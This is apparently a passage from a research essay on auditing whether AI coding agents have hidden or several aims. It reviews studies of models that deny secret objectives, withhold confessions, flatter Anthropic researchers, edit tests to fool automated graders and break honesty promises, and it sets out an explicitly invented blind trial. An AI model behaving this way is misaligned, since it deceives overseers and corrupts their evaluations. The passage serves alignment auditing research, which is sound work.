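The models in AuditBench also confessed readily until the researchers trained them not to. That suggests they had the information and learned to withhold it, which makes them better examples of deliberate misreporting than of an aim that a model can't access.

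One of the 14 behaviours resembles the coding agent with two aims. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages itself, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator who doesn't think to vary the reader can easily miss an aim that depends on the reader.

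In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a form of candour training on known objectives. They told GPT-4.1 to pursue a secret objective alongside the user's, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more. When questioned, the model denied having one. They then fine-tuned it on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question and truthfully said whether its answer was right. Its F1 score, which here combines the share of secret objectives it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the objectives' details, depending on the task.

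Unlike AuditBench, this experiment included runs in which the model had nothing to hide, so it measures false alarms. But the model could read its secret objective in the prompt, and it admitted to the objective whether or not it had acted on it. The company's agent has no such text describing an aim it acquired in training.

The table sorts these cases by how many aims they have, using "aim" loosely, and how well the model describes them.

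| | Described correctly | Described wrongly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| One aim | Betley's risk-taking models; the models of Zhong and colleagues that give the true rule | The 2025 model by Marks and colleagues; the models of Zhong and colleagues that give a false rule; most models of Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Several aims | The characters of Plunkett and colleagues, in part; the model of Li and colleagues after candour training | The model that favours Anthropic's researchers; models with backdoors; the model of Li and colleagues before candour training |

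The bottom row contains little evidence, and none from a model that acquired two broad aims in training and sincerely reports only one. The coding agent would be such a model if it had several aims. None of these studies ran all four tests on both kinds of model, though other studies may have.

### A blind trial with coding agents

A trial could start from 40 copies of one open coding model. The builders train 20 copies to aim for a high score no matter who marks the work. They train the other 20 to aim for a high score when a program marks the work, but for correct code when a person reads it. All 40 also learn from the same examples to say "I aim for correct code". If only one group had this training, the testers might detect traces of it and mistake them for a difference in aims. The builders measure each copy's behaviour after all the training, since every round can change it.

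On ordinary tasks, the gap between what the models report and what they do should be the same in both groups. For example, both groups might edit tests in about 5% of cases when an attentive reader checks the work, and in about 88% when the checker is a program that an edit can fool. Such matching is feasible, since Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted the same behaviour by several training methods and adjusted the amount of training until most versions showed it at rates within six percentage points of a reference version.

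Planting two aims is hard. If an agent meets only attentive readers in training, it may learn the single aim of getting the best mark from whoever is marking, since that would fit every example. The builders therefore have to include careless readers and reward correct code even when the reader would have accepted an edit. The testers then need a reader who is careless in a way that the training left out. If the agents trained with hurried readers, for instance, the testers could use one who missed obvious faults in past reviews.

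Before the trial, the builders check the agents in further situations that the testers never see, and drop any agent that didn't learn its intended aims. This gives the test of behaviour an advantage over the other three, because every remaining agent has already passed a similar check.

A separate team then runs each test. It receives the agents under code numbers, doesn't know how many belong to each group, and sets its thresholds in advance on practice agents. For each agent it answers "one", "several" or "can't tell". The results below are invented.

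| Test | Single-aim agents: one / several / can't tell | Two-aim agents: one / several / can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour follow one variable? | 16 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 15 / 2 |
| Does changing the stated reason change behaviour? | 13 / 2 / 5 | 5 / 12 / 3 |
| Do reports predict new choices? | 11 / 4 / 5 | 5 / 10 / 5 |
| Does the gap persist without pressure? | 5 / 3 / 12 | 4 / 5 / 11 |

In this example, the behaviour test is 15/2 = 7.5 times as likely to return "several" for a two-aim agent as for a single-aim agent. For the pressure test, the ratio is only 5/3 ≈ 1.7, so the company would learn little from it about how many aims an agent has.

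The trial can also show whether the tests make the same mistakes. If the behaviour and stated-reason tests were independent, two verdicts of "several" would be 7.5 × 6 = 45 times as likely under two aims as under one. But suppose both tests wrongly give "several" for the same two single-aim agents, and both correctly give it for 11 of the two-aim agents. The two verdicts together are then 11/2 = 5.5 times as likely under two aims, which is weaker evidence than the behaviour test's verdict alone.

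Twenty agents per group would give only rough estimates. If the tests made two errors in 20, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. With ten errors in 100, the range would be about 5% to 18%. A larger trial could also include agents that describe their aims correctly, to check that the tests don't find a misdescription in every agent.

### Are planted aims too easy to read?

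A test could pass this trial and still fail on the company's agent, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic may plant an aim that is easier to detect than one that emerged during long, varied training.

There is good evidence that tests using activations give the right answer when the aims are known. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals as both processed the openings of random web pages. The pages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference in activations still revealed its subject. For a model with a planted love of cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An automated investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models,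 and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be detected. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried four ways of reading the quirks from activations. Success varied widely even when the quirks were equally strong. It was often lower when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a real aim might arise. In AuditBench, the investigator relied mostly on conversation, and its average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method. The builders should therefore use several training methods and report the error rates for each, because rates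 from one may not hold for another.

Planting an aim can also make a model harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Results from the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most for the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some planted aims are hard to read because the training that planted them damaged the model.

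Such damage could also cause false splits, because a damaged agent with one aim might choose so inconsistently that it appears to have two. This error would be rarer with an ordinary agent. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that planting behaviour that depends on oversight made models' preferences less coherent, although the loss of coherence was smaller than in earlier planted models. The builders could estimate the effect of the damage by fine-tuning extra agents on the same amount of neutral material.

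Evidence is mixed on whether models report planted preferences more easily than their default ones. Plunkett and colleagues also tested the weights that the models used by default for characters they had never trained on. The models' reports correlated with these weights at 0.46 and 0.40, not far below the 0.54 and 0.50 for planted weights. A model could infer many of its default weights from common sense, for example because most people want a larger condo. It couldn't infer the planted weights this way because they were random, so the difference in self-knowledge may be larger than the difference between the correlations.

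Højmark and colleagues have the most direct evidence about aims that nobody planted. They applied their method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of runs when the invented documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So a method checked on planted aims can pick up something similar in a model that researchers didn't train for the purpose. The earlier version's gap was only 16 points, though. A trial that planted only strong aims wouldn't show how often the tests miss weak ones, so the builders should plant some weak aims too.

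They could also train more agents in the ordinary way, varying only the share of tasks that a flawed program marks, from none to all. Nobody would know what aims these agents had acquired, but if the tests work, they should detect more score-seeking as that share rises. If the results are unrelated to the share, the company should distrust the tests, however well they did on planted aims.
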